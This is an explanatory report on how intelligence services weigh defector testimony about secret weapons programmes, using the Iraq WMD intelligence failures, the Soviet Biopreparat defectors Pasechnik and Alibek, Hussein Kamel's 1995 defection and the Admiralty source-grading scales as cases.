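# How reliable is defector testimony about secret weapons programs?

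## How an insider's account becomes evidence

Defector testimony is what a person who has left a state or organisation tells outsiders about its secrets. Governments and international inspectors have long used it to look for hidden nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Strictly speaking, a defector leaves one side's service for the other's, but writers on weapons intelligence often also use the word for asylum seekers who describe their former work. This report uses the broader sense because the same tests apply to both groups.

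A secret weapons program leaves few traces. From above, a laboratory that grows anthrax can look like one that makes vaccine. There may be few people who know which it is, and when one of them defects, outsiders usually cannot check his account until they can enter the building, which may take years or require a war.

Governments can underestimate a secret weapons program or overestimate it, and the United States did both with Iraq. President George W. Bush set up the WMD Commission (2005) in February 2004 to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. According to the commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, American agencies judged in November 1990 that Iraq would probably have no nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated program. After the Gulf War of 1991, defectors and other sources revealed a program far larger than any intelligence service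 had supposed. In October 2002 the agencies wrongly concluded in a joint written judgement, the National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had active weapons programs. The commission did not blame them for missing what only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew, and it thought that even a source among those advisers would have left doubts.

### The path of one report

Suppose a technician from a vaccine plant asks for asylum abroad. He says, in his own language, that there was a big steel vessel in a locked hall and that the foreman said it was for the army.

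The interpreter is the first to hear the technician's account. The technician might use a word that can mean a storage tank, a boiler or a fermenter, and the interpreter has to pick one. If he picks "fermenter", he adds a claim about biology that the technician never made. He can also lose the technician's hesitation, because "I suppose" and "I saw" may sound equally fluent in translation.

The debriefer, the officer who questions the source, comes next. A good debriefer adds a great deal to the account by having the technician draw the hall and asking him who held the key and how he can be sure of the date. An asylum seeker who is asked three times by a bad debriefer whether the vessel could have held anthrax learns which answer keeps the conversation going. The debriefer often works for the source's handler, the person or service that recruits, questions, pays or protects a source and passes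 on what he says. Handlers gain standing from productive sources, so they have something to lose if a source turns out to know little.

A reports officer then cuts hours of notes down to a page or two and removes whatever might identify the man. The page may read, "A source with direct access reports that the plant operates a fermenter for the army." It no longer mentions that he heard this from the foreman, so hearsay reads as observation. Sometimes a foreign intelligence service, known as a liaison service, does all of this work. It shares the source's reports, often without giving access to the source, and its partners may never see more than the page.

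The analyst compares the page with satellite pictures, purchase records and older reports. This comparison can clarify what the technician's remark means, but it is also where the analyst's expectations can do the most damage. According to the WMD Commission, analysts of Iraq began with a reasonable hypothesis, that a state which had hidden weapons before was probably hiding them again. They came to presume this, and then put contrary evidence down to "denial and deception", the intelligence term for a state's efforts to hide a program and mislead observers. For instance, Iraq said that some aluminium tubes it was trying to buy were for rockets. The tubes matched, in dimensions and material, those of rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts called the explanation a cover story. An analyst who presumes that a program exists will take our technician's report as confirmation,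 and a colleague's report that the hall was empty as a sign that the regime hides things well.

The account reaches political readers last, and they may see only one sentence of it. The commission criticised the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles the president receives each morning, for leaving little room for doubt in the text and none in the headlines. So even if no one along the way lies, a remark about a locked hall could reach a head of government as news of a germ-weapons plant.

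### Four questions about a witness

It is tempting to ask simply whether a defector is telling the truth. That runs together four questions which can have different answers.

A source's access is what he was in a position to see, hear or read at first hand. The technician had access to a hall with a vessel in it, but not to the order specifying the vessel's purpose. A high rank would not have guaranteed access to the order, because secret programs keep even senior people in separate compartments.

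The value of an insider's account depends partly on whether he understood what he saw. A driver can describe a pipe accurately but be wrong about its purpose. A specialist can wrongly assume that a neighbouring building was used for work in his own field.

Defectors want asylum, money, revenge or a place in the next government. Truthful defectors have these motives too, so a motive to lie cannot settle whether a defector is honest, but it can help the debriefer decide which claims to question most closely.

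Analysts need to consider whether someone controls the defector. A state can send a false defector or threaten the family of a real one. An exile group can coach a defector before introducing him. A controlled defector may even be sincere, if whoever controls him gave him false information and let him leave with it.

A witness can pass all four tests and still be wrong. According to the commission, only a few advisers knew about some of Saddam's decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy chemical and biological stocks. An Iraqi general outside that group could have said in good faith that the weapons still existed.

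### Vetting, corroboration and recall

Vetting, which American agencies also call asset validation, means checking a source's identity, access, motives and freedom from outside control. Corroboration is evidence for the disputed claim that is independent of both the source and wherever the source got the claim. If a technician says that a vessel at his plant made weapons, payroll records showing that he worked there would help vet him, and a photograph of the hall where he said the vessel stood would support his access. Neither would do much to show that the vessel made weapons, because a liar who worked there would pass both checks. A purchase order for weapons-grade equipment, found in a supplier's own files, would be corroboration.

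Circular reporting makes a single claim look corroborated. A technician tells a friend, the friend tells an exile newspaper, and a second intelligence service picks up the story and issues a report that looks like a new source, so one claim now appears as three. Repetition alone can have a similar effect. The WMD Commission warned that daily articles on one topic give an impression of confirmation even when they all rest on the same source. An agency can guard against this by tracing each report to its origin before counting it, but not if its partners conceal their sources.

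When a source turns out to have invented things, the agency should issue a fabrication notice to warn readers about the source and recall the reports it has already issued. The recall matters because an old report carries no visible link to the notice, so an analyst who finds the report in a database may never learn about the fabrication. This happened before the Iraq war, when Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the Security Council included material from a source whom American intelligence had officially discredited almost a year earlier. The commission found no uniform rule requiring agencies to reissue or recall such reports.

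### The Admiralty grades

Intelligence services have a shorthand for some of this: they grade the source with a letter and the information with a number. Britain's naval intelligence division devised the system during the Second World War, NATO adopted it, and the U.S. Army's *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006) has an appendix on a source and information reliability matrix. The definitions below are condensed from NATO's January 2003 standard, using the text that Valentina Dragos posted to a technical forum. The examples are hypothetical.

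| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A, completely reliable | Tried and trusted | An engineer whose reports have held up for ten years |
| B, usually reliable | Successful before, with some doubt in this case | An engineer with a good record, now describing a building new to him |
| C, fairly reliable | Used occasionally, deserves some confidence | A driver with two earlier reports, both roughly right |
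| D, not usually reliable | Wrong more often than right | A broker whose tips mostly fail |
| E, unreliable | Deserves no confidence | An exile who has forged documents |
| F, cannot be judged | Never used before | A technician who arrived last week |
| 1, confirmed by other sources | Certainly of a different origin from what is already on file | A supplier's own records show the fermenter that the source described |
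| 2, probably true | Earlier reports make it likely, though their independence is uncertain | Three exiles describe the fermenter, and they may know one another |
| 3, possibly true | Fits the target's known behaviour | The state has bought fermenters before, but nobody else mentions this one |
| 4, doubtful | Tends to conflict with that behaviour | The fermenter is in a ministry that has never done such work |
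| 5, improbable | Contradicts earlier reports outright | The fermenter is in a hall that earlier reports describe as derelict |
| 6, cannot be judged | Nothing to compare it with | The claim concerns a plant and an agent unknown to anyone |

Under the standard, raters must judge the source's reliability (the letter) and the report's credibility (the number) independently. A probably true report from a usually reliable source gets B2. The same source's next report gets B6 if nobody can judge whether it is true.

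The scale puts defectors at a disadvantage and makes them harder to judge. A newcomer starts at F whatever he knows, and may start at F6 if his information is new. Grades 3 to 5 measure how well a report fits what the service already believes, so a man who had described the true size of Iraq's nuclear program in 1990 might well have earned a 4, while a fabricator who repeats the prevailing view can expect at least a 3. Grade 2 is also weaker than it sounds, because it explicitly allows for circular reporting.

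Raters do not keep the scales apart either. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises an earlier study of an Army field exercise in which 87% of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were B2. Some matching is natural, since good sources send more true reports. But if a rater gives a report a 2 because its source is a B, the reader counts the letter and the number as two reasons to believe the report when there is only one.

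Samet then tested 37 Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. In one task, a computer fault had wiped out half of each rating, and the captains had to estimate the missing half from the other. Ten of them treated the scales as independent, as the manual required. The other 27 expected a good source grade to go with a good information grade. In another task, each captain chose 100 times between two reports, one with the better source grade and the other with the better information grade (for example, A3 against C1). They chose the report with the better information grade 72% of the time, and 78% of the time when they repeated the task two weeks later.

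The captains also assigned probabilities to the grades. On average, they gave an E1 report, which comes from an unreliable source but is confirmed by others, a 75% chance of being true. They gave an A5 report, which is improbable but comes from a completely reliable source, 38%. That ordering is defensible if the confirmation is independent. If it traces back to the same source, an unreliable source's story gets a 75% rating without any real corroboration. The captains disagreed about what the words meant, too. When "fairly reliable" appeared without an information grade, the probabilities they gave it ranged from 40% to 80%.

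In a newer study, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed graded items to 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. Asked how likely an item was to be accurate, the analysts put E1 above A5, much as the captains had, but showed no clear preference in milder conflicts such as A3 against C1. The public showed no clear preference in any pair. When asked instead how *trustworthy* the information was, the analysts favoured the item with the better source in every pair. Both studies presented the grades with almost none of the detail of a real case, so the results may not carry over to analysts' everyday work. Still, readers evidently do not all interpret an unexplained B2 the same way.

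### Iraq and its inspectors

Most of the best-documented cases concern Iraq, because the United Nations spent years there trying to check the government's claims. After the Gulf War, *Security Council resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to inspect sites Iraq declared and any others the commission chose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered the nuclear program.

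Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. On 18 April 1991, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, it declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles and said that it had no biological weapons program. UNSCOM began its first chemical inspection on 9 June.

Iraq was required to disclose everything, inspectors were to verify what it disclosed, and the weapons were to be disposed of under international supervision. Iraq broke the first and last of these requirements. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) records Iraq's later acknowledgment that it had decided in 1991 to limit its disclosures so that it could keep substantial prohibited weapons. Iraq also destroyed large quantities of weapons in secret, with no inspector present. This did lasting harm to what anyone could know about the weapons, and eventually to Iraq's own case, because inspectors could not distinguish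 in their accounts between a weapon destroyed without witnesses or records and one that Iraq had hidden.

The inspectors worked from declarations, documents, site visits, information from governments and interviews with Iraqi staff, but real gaps remained. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent shortly after the war. When inspectors recovered a dozen mustard shells at a former storage site in 1997 and 1998, the agent inside was still 94 to 97% pure. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove that it kept prohibited items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, arguing that Iraq had the duty to disclose and controlled the most important information. Putting that duty on Iraq was sound for a disarmament regime, but it did not justify concluding that whatever Iraq could not account for still existed, as outsiders readily did.

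UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and inspections did not resume until November 2002. For almost four years, no inspector could check a defector's claim about an Iraqi site.

Hussein Kamel and the informant code-named Curveball both described Iraq's weapons programs, but they differed in rank, in access and in who could question them. Kamel, a general at the top of Iraq's weapons effort, defected in August 1995 and spoke to inspectors who could still return to Baghdad with questions. Curveball, an obscure asylum seeker in Germany, told his story after the inspectors had left Iraq, to an allied intelligence service that kept him largely out of American reach. Both accounts can be checked against the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion.

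## Two scientists from the Soviet biological weapons program

A few years before Hussein Kamel left Iraq, two scientists gave Britain and the United States an inside account of the Soviet germ-weapons program, which was far larger than Iraq's. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Kanatjan Alibekov, who later took the name Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992. Both came from Biopreparat, which the Soviet government founded in 1973 to develop biological weapons behind a civilian front. Alibek had been its deputy director.

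The Soviet Union had promised not to do such work when it ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975 and forbids states to develop, produce or transfer biological weapons. Along with Britain and the United States, it was one of the convention's three depositaries, the states that keep the treaty's official texts. The Soviet Union declared at ratification that it had no biological weapons, and the convention provided for no inspections.

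Pasechnik and Alibek both correctly told their debriefers that this was false. But Alibek kept making public claims for years, and specialists reject several of them.

### Doubts before 1989

In 1979 anthrax killed residents of the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) points out that a military biological weapons plant stood just upwind of the affected neighbourhood. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while the CIA blamed weapons research. The Americans had some medical evidence, since the dead lacked the gastric or skin symptoms that contaminated beef would normally cause, according to the Sacramento State course reader *Weeks 9 & 10*. Some Western scientists accepted the Soviet explanation anyway. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, according to University of Maryland (2013) slides on Milton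 Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the program. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Americans were harming the treaty.

Critics of the American position were right to doubt the Reagan administration's separate accusation that the Soviet Union had supplied fungal toxins, nicknamed Yellow Rain, for use in Asia. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that the Soviet program never produced such toxins. A scientist who had doubted that accusation had some grounds for caution about Sverdlovsk too.

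Christopher Davis, who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff from 1987 to 1996, said in a PBS Frontline interview, *Dr. Christopher Davis*, that he and his colleagues were sure by the mid-to-late 1980s that the Soviet Union had a substantial offensive program. Academics criticized them a good deal for this view. Many people believed that the United States had given up germ weapons in 1969 because they did not work, and so saw no reason for the Soviets to build them. Davis calls this belief a myth and says the American program had been highly successful. Even people who accepted that a Soviet program existed argued about whether it was tactical, for use on a battlefield, or strategic, for use against whole populations.

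David Kelly, a British biological weapons inspector, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the agencies had an impressive catalogue of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but that it took Pasechnik to make the case credible enough for senior policy makers. So the resistance to Pasechnik's account had little to do with his honesty. He was describing weapons that many thought useless, on a scale few had imagined, in a country whose leader was cutting other arsenals. Western leaders also did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev. When President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, Pasechnik was already talking to the British, but Bush did not raise the subject.

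### The debriefing and the protest

Pasechnik asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. Once British intelligence had verified his identity, he spent months answering questions from Davis and specialists in other fields. Davis told PBS Frontline that his heart sank when he read the first message about Pasechnik, because it pointed to a strategic program. Pasechnik described a large, secret network that had worked on weapons continuously since the early 1970s. He said its scientists were trying to engineer more dangerous germs.

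Technical questioning of this kind can expose an impostor quickly, since few people could invent consistent answers about growing, drying and storing plague. But it mostly tests a defector's background, such as whether he ran a weapons laboratory, and his questioners still have only his word for what happened in other laboratories. Davis and his colleagues were also not neutral, because they had been criticized for believing in a Soviet program and Pasechnik's account vindicated them.

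According to the University of Maryland slides, a remark Pasechnik made during his debriefing led officials to rediscover an old American deception operation. From the mid-1960s until 1971, American agencies had fed Soviet intelligence false information about germ weapons, which toward the end included the claim that the United States still had a secret offensive program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found no mention of the operation in the Politburo papers available to them, and none of their informants had heard of it. Even so, a Soviet scientist who said in good faith that the Americans had never stopped might have been repeating a story the Americans had planted.

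On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest based largely on Pasechnik's account. The Soviet government denied everything. Alibek carried one of the written replies to the foreign ministry, and the slides report that deputy minister Viktor Karpov told him there that none of it was true. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. An innocent government would also have denied the accusations, so at the time Western officials learned little from the protest about whether Pasechnik was right.

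Hoffman has since obtained papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official. They show that in January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed being slightly more open about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that exchanging information with the Americans would contradict Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down. On 15 May, the day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the military industries, wrote to Gorbachev about the program. He reported that by 1985 the military had 12 "recipes" for biological weapons and the means to use them.

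These papers are the best corroboration in the case. Soviet officials wrote them for one another, from their own knowledge, and had good reason to keep them from the West. Pasechnik's defection prompted some of them, but their contents did not come from him. The papers are not wholly candid, since Zaikov gave even Gorbachev a selective account and mixed some disinformation into it. They also could not help anyone who had to judge Pasechnik's testimony in 1990.

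### What the visitors saw in January 1991

Gorbachev responded to the pressure by inviting a joint British and American team to visit Biopreparat sites. Diplomats then negotiated at length over team size, vaccinations and conditions of access, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The team went to four institutes in January 1991. According to David Kelly, it chose them because Pasechnik knew them well and could supply recent detail.

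At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials closed the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol test chambers to the visitors, citing quarantine rules that Kelly calls spurious. Davis's group reached a large six-sided steel chamber, but the light did not work. When Davis took a small torch from a colleague, a Soviet official seized his hand and held it for several minutes, apparently mistaking the torch for a secret sampling device. The chamber's inner door was heavily dented. Davis asked what had caused the dents if nobody had set off explosions inside, and his hosts said that workmen had used a hammer to make the door fit.

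At Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad, the hosts said the explosive test chambers were for agriculture and the milling machines were for grinding salt. At Vector, a virus institute in Koltsovo, Siberia, technical staff said they were researching smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. The Soviet Union was supposed to hold live smallpox virus only at a repository in Moscow. Davis recalls sitting in a room at Vector for about an hour while his hosts telephoned around the site to decide what to say.

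The visits were an independent check on Pasechnik in the sense that neither the dents in the door at Obolensk nor the statements by staff at Koltsovo came from him. But the visitors had picked the sites using his information and judged the answers against it, and one of his debriefers was on the team. Relying on him was sensible, because without his account they would hardly have known which room to ask for. It also meant that the team tested his account where his knowledge was strongest, and success there was weaker evidence about places he knew only by reputation.

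The findings were also better evidence against the cover story than for an offensive weapons program. Biopreparat had a fallback story for people who had seen too much to believe the work was civilian: its institutes were developing defences against germ weapons. A defensive laboratory might also want to scatter germs with explosives, for example to test masks or detectors. The dented door was strong evidence against the stories about agriculture and salt, but weaker evidence of an offensive purpose. The scale of the sites and the evasions about smallpox pointed further towards offence. Kelly judged that the visits of 1991 and later years confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites they covered but never produced a "smoking gun".

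### Yeltsin's admission and Alibek's arrival

The Russian government admitted the violation before Alibek told the Americans anything. In early 1992 President Boris Yeltsin told the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, that the program had continued and that he would try to end it. In September Russia signed a joint statement with Britain and the United States acknowledging that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

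Part of President Yeltsin's confession may have been circular. American officials had repeatedly given Soviet leaders versions of a CIA summary drawn from Pasechnik's debriefings, and at the end of 1991 they gave a memorandum to the Russian foreign minister. If Yeltsin had learned of the program only from those papers, his admission would have merely repeated Pasechnik's account. The University of Maryland slides suggest that he knew more than that, because one of his own deputies had also given him a good report. The September statement also acknowledged "experimental" production until March 1992, more than two years after Pasechnik had left. Pasechnik cannot have been the source for that, although another defector from his old institute had come forward by then.

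Yeltsin was a poor witness to the details. Davis told PBS Frontline that Yeltsin spoke of research on how various substances influence human genes. Davis found this chilling and thought it might hint at weapons aimed at people with particular genes. One of Yeltsin's generals later called the remark a mix-up. Yeltsin's wording was not in doubt, but it was unclear what he had meant, and he had no training in genetics.

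Alibek arrived that autumn. His defection partly confirmed Pasechnik's revelations, though the New York Times obituary of Pasechnik (Saxon, 2001) states this without qualification. Alibek had his own access, and David Kelly thought he had a better overview of Biopreparat than Pasechnik. But the two men had worked for the same organisation, where they would have heard some of the same things from the same colleagues. By 1992 Alibek's questioners also knew what Pasechnik had said, and Russia had admitted the essentials, so if Alibek had wanted to please them, he could have guessed what they expected to hear.

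Alibek was most valuable on matters that Pasechnik could not have known. He had been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits, and he confirmed firsthand that his colleagues had deceived the visitors, both beforehand and on the day. That explained the closed laboratories and the hosts' odd answers.

Few Americans could question Alibek properly. One was Bill Patrick, who had developed biological weapons for the Army until President Nixon ended the program. Preston (1998), in *The Bioweaponeers*, an article for The New Yorker, inferred that Patrick must have taken part in the debriefing, because nobody else in the government would have understood Alibek so well. The two became close friends, and Alibek spent a Christmas with Patrick's family. If Preston was right, their friendship probably made Patrick less willing to look for mistakes that few others could have caught.

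The teams visited more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, they found hardened buildings for large-scale production, aerosol test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. Alibek had once run the Omutninsk plant, so these findings supported his testimony too. Russia never opened its military laboratories to the teams, and the visits gradually stopped.

### What specialists accept and what they dispute

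Leitenberg and Zilinskas based their history on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers and declassified British and American documents, according to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. Their account supports both defectors' main claim that the Soviet Union expanded its program after signing the treaty and used Biopreparat as a cover for much of it. The program's weapons agents included anthrax, plague, tularemia and smallpox, and its scientists used genetic engineering to make germs that could resist antibiotics or evade vaccines. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012), a report on the two historians' findings, puts the number of finished recipes at 12, which matches Zaikov's letter, and production of some agents at hundreds of tons.

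Alibek's account of the missiles is the clearest case of a claim that went too far. He told Preston about warheads designed to carry smallpox, plague and anthrax to American cities, with cooling systems to keep the germs alive and parachutes to bring them down. He reasoned that a country able to bring a cosmonaut back from space alive could do the same for a virus. This is an argument that such a weapon was possible, but it gives no reason to think that anyone had built one.

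According to the University of Maryland slides, no such missile existed, American intelligence did not believe one did, and Alibek did not make the claim in his debriefings. The claim had some basis, since the Soviets tested a warhead system on an older missile in the 1970s. They also began work on a biological version of the large SS-18, but it stalled. Their actual weapons were cluster bombs and spray tanks for medium-range aircraft. This greatly changes how Americans should assess the threat, since Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought Europe was the more likely target.

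Alibek's claims about engineered viruses went wrong in a similar way. He said that Soviet scientists had combined smallpox with Ebola. The slides describe a project called Chimera to put exotic genes into viruses, but their example pairs Ebola with vaccinia, the much milder relative of smallpox that doctors use as a vaccine. Vector's director, Lev Sandakhchiev, also admitted to experiments that combined vaccinia with other viruses. Alibek's claim is not absurd, because a researcher might well try a technique on vaccinia before moving on to smallpox. Davis told PBS Frontline that the work was "right at the edge" of what the program could do. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that the Soviets had tested some engineered agents and had them ready by 1990, but never stockpiled any.

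The dispute over smallpox is mostly about quantity. In their commentary in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, Atlas and Clover treat it as beyond question that the Soviets developed smallpox as a weapon, but they attribute the claim of enormous production capacity to Alibek alone. Preston wrote that the Soviets always had at least 20 tons of dry smallpox in storage, but did not name a source for the figure.

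Alibek also claimed that Soviet troops had accidentally infected themselves with tularemia, a bacterial disease, when they used it against the German army at Stalingrad in 1942, about eight years before he was born. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* repeats this as his view, while Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it spurious.

### Why his claims grew

One explanation is that a defector starts with what he knows first-hand and, when that runs out, moves on to rumour and inference because people still want to hear from him. Alibek fits this fairly well. The government paid him consulting fees while he was briefing officials, but these had stopped by early 1998, as Preston noted, and he had a family to support. He appeared on national television that February and published his memoir, *Biohazard*, in 1999. By 2002 he was president of Advanced Biosystems and was warning in *Biological Weapons in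 the 21st Century* that germ weapons had become a real threat "as never before".

A later Los Angeles Times investigation, *Selling the threat of bioterrorism*, put the grants and contracts associated with Alibek at $28 million. He was also raising money for a drug factory in Ukraine, which he hoped would supply the American government's emergency stockpile, and he said that an attack could kill "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of people. Asked about his motives, he said that his focus had been scientific and that he wanted to raise awareness of biological weapons. His financial interest is compatible with a sincere belief in the danger.

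The same investigation quoted Philip Russell, a physician and retired Army general, who separated Alibek's first-hand knowledge of anthrax from what he had only heard about smallpox and Ebola. Alibek's career supports this distinction. He had led the team that developed a new weapons-grade form of anthrax, but the virus work was done at Vector, whose director reported to him, and the missiles belonged to the military. As a senior manager, he would have read plans and progress reports for projects he never saw finished. He could have exaggerated without inventing anything if he later remembered a plan as an achievement.

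The timing is harder to establish. The missile claim is the best evidence that Alibek's story changed over time, because it appears in his public account and, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, not in his debriefings. But the debriefing records remain largely secret, and a topic can be missing from them because nobody asked about it. Davis, who had debriefed Pasechnik, also spoke to PBS Frontline as if the Soviets had managed to put living germs on long-range missiles, so Alibek was not the only person who believed it. He may also have believed the Stalingrad story long before he told it to Americans.

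Some of the exaggeration came from Alibek's audience. When Preston asked where the unemployed Soviet weapons scientists had gone, Alibek answered, "No one knows where they are." Preston then guessed that they might have gone to Iraq, Syria, Libya and several other countries, and wrote that Alibek's anthrax might be among the more common biological weapons in the world. Leitenberg and Zilinskas later found that no pathogens had been transferred. They identified roughly ten to twelve scientists who had gone to Iran, none from Biopreparat's four main institutes.

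Scholars still repeat some of the weaker claims. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, writes that Soviet scientists may have crossed smallpox with Ebola. She has interviewed more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists, so Alibek is not her only source, but she repeatedly cites his memoir for how the program worked. When the same claim appears in the memoir, The New Yorker and a journal article, the repetition may be circular reporting.

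Pasechnik left much less to dispute. The Spectator (1993) was the first in the British press to name him, more than three years after he defected, and he never became a public authority on the threat as Alibek did. He may have been a more careful witness than Alibek, but his debriefings are still secret, and so are any mistakes he made in them. A source's story can also grow without fame or a business to encourage it, since Curveball's account changed while his handlers were still questioning him in private. In Alibek's case, it would have helped to record when he first made each claim and whether he had seen the thing himself, read about it or heard it from a colleague. His testimony about his anthrax work would then have kept its value without giving anyone a reason to believe in the missiles.

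## Hussein Kamel in August 1995

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's cousin and son-in-law, was a general who had run Iraq's weapons programs for long periods. Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had once had an offensive biological program. Kamel fled to Jordan on the night of 7 August, and on 17 August Iraq admitted that it had put germs and toxins into bombs and missile warheads. UN inspectors did not interview him until 22 August, so the dates do not support the common claim that his testimony exposed Iraq's biological weapons. He still deserves a good deal of credit, mostly for defecting, because the Iraqi government was afraid of what he might say.

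### What inspectors knew before he left

UNSCOM was slow to suspect a large biological program. In the spring of 1994, according to the chronology CBW Events, an inspection report concluded that UNSCOM knew all there was to know about Iraq's biological work. Iraq said at the time that ten people had done some basic military research and stopped in 1990.

Inspectors changed their minds largely because of Iraq's purchases of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. UNSCOM reported on 10 April (United Nations, 1995) that an Iraqi import office had bought nearly 39 tonnes of it in 1988, supposedly for hospitals to diagnose infections. Iraqi hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted them almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. Hospitals also need packs of a kilogram or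 less, because the medium spoils quickly once opened, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the growth medium still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed all of it and the paperwork after the Gulf War. By Iraq's account, none had gone to regions without riots. Iraqi officials produced documents as evidence that a health ministry store had received the medium, but later admitted that they had "recreated" the documents.

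Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq said it had built to make animal feed, also looked suspicious. Its animal house had filters of the kind laboratories use to contain infectious material, and no foreign contractor had visited the plant. Iraq had given a false destination for a fermenter it bought for Al Hakam. It had also acquired a dryer that could turn bacteria into particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, a good size for spreading them through the air. Iraq denied trying to order virulent strains of anthrax, but a supplier confirmed that it had.

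UNSCOM concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had made biological agents for weapons. It inferred this from purchases, suppliers' records and site visits, so its published case did not depend on an insider's word. But it could not infer from this evidence that Iraq had put the agents into weapons, since a country can grow tonnes of bacteria without loading them into bombs.

Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, treated disclosure about biological weapons as something to trade. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 20 June, he told UNSCOM's executive chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, that Iraq wanted the inspectors to close their chemical, missile and nuclear files, and that it would settle the biological issue in late June if the prospects for ending sanctions then looked good. Ekeus later told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that Aziz had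 also asked him that year to offer the American national security adviser, Tony Lake, information about terrorist networks in return for a softer line on sanctions, but Lake declined.

On 1 July Iraqi officials told Ekeus that Iraq had run an offensive program and made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but they denied having put any in weapons. UNSCOM's chronology attributes this admission to its own investigations and "irrefutable evidence". UNSCOM had an interest in taking the credit, but the admission clearly came before Kamel left. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995), a magazine item dated 30 July, reported it more than a week before his departure.

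### Baghdad reverses itself

In July Saddam Hussein threatened to stop cooperating with the inspectors, and his foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August for progress on sanctions. On 4 August Iraq gave Ekeus what it called its full, final and complete biological declaration, in which it still denied having any weapons. The next day Aziz repeated the deadline.

Kamel left two days later. In an interview for Time the following month, he told Dean Fischer that he had pretended to be going to a conference in Bulgaria. He crossed the border in an official motorcade and reached Amman at 3:30 a.m.

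The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 11 October records what Iraq did next. On 13 August General Amer Rashid, the oil minister and a former head of the military industries, invited Ekeus back. He wrote that the government had now discovered Kamel had been hiding information about the weapons programs. On 14 August Aziz dropped the deadline. On 17 August, with Ekeus in Baghdad, Iraq withdrew the declaration it had made less than two weeks earlier and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 warheads for its Al Hussein missile, a modified Scud, with biological agents shortly before the Gulf War. Over the next two days it also admitted having built its own Scud-type engines.

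Ekeus still had no documents, and on 20 August he complained publicly. As his team prepared to leave for the airfield, Amer Rashid asked him to stop on the way at a farm that Rashid said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the team found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and some prohibited missile parts. Press accounts of the find vary. Patrick Cockburn, writing from Amman for The Independent, described 147 boxes of documents on germ warfare, and The Christian Science Monitor's *How Arms Sleuths Battle Iraqi Deceit* put the total at more than a million pages. UNSCOM's inventory came to well over half a million pages, most of them about the nuclear program.

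Ekeus then flew to Amman and met Kamel for the first time since the defection. So neither the admission about the warheads nor the farm documents can have resulted from anything Kamel told UNSCOM.

They could have resulted from what he said to others. The Los Angeles Times' *Regime's Priority Was Blueprints, Not Arsenal, Defector Told U.N.*, published after the 2003 invasion, includes Ekeus's recollections and reports that American, British and Jordanian intelligence officers all questioned Kamel in Amman, but it does not give the dates or contents of those sessions. Kamel told Fischer that he had not met any Americans, but Fischer's sources said Kamel had met CIA officials, and Fischer thought he was almost certainly lying.

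There is slightly more evidence of what Kamel told the Jordanians. In a secret paper from late August, published by the Wilson Center as *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service* (1995), Iraqi officers wrote that Kamel had told King Hussein of Iraqi plans to attack Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and that the king had passed this on to the Americans. Kamel said much the same to Ekeus on 22 August. The officers treated this as a leak and connected it with an Iraqi document about such an invasion, which suggests that Kamel was not making it up. None of it concerned biological weapons. Kamel may have told the CIA about the warheads before 17 August, but the Iraqi government did not need to know that he had, because it knew he could.

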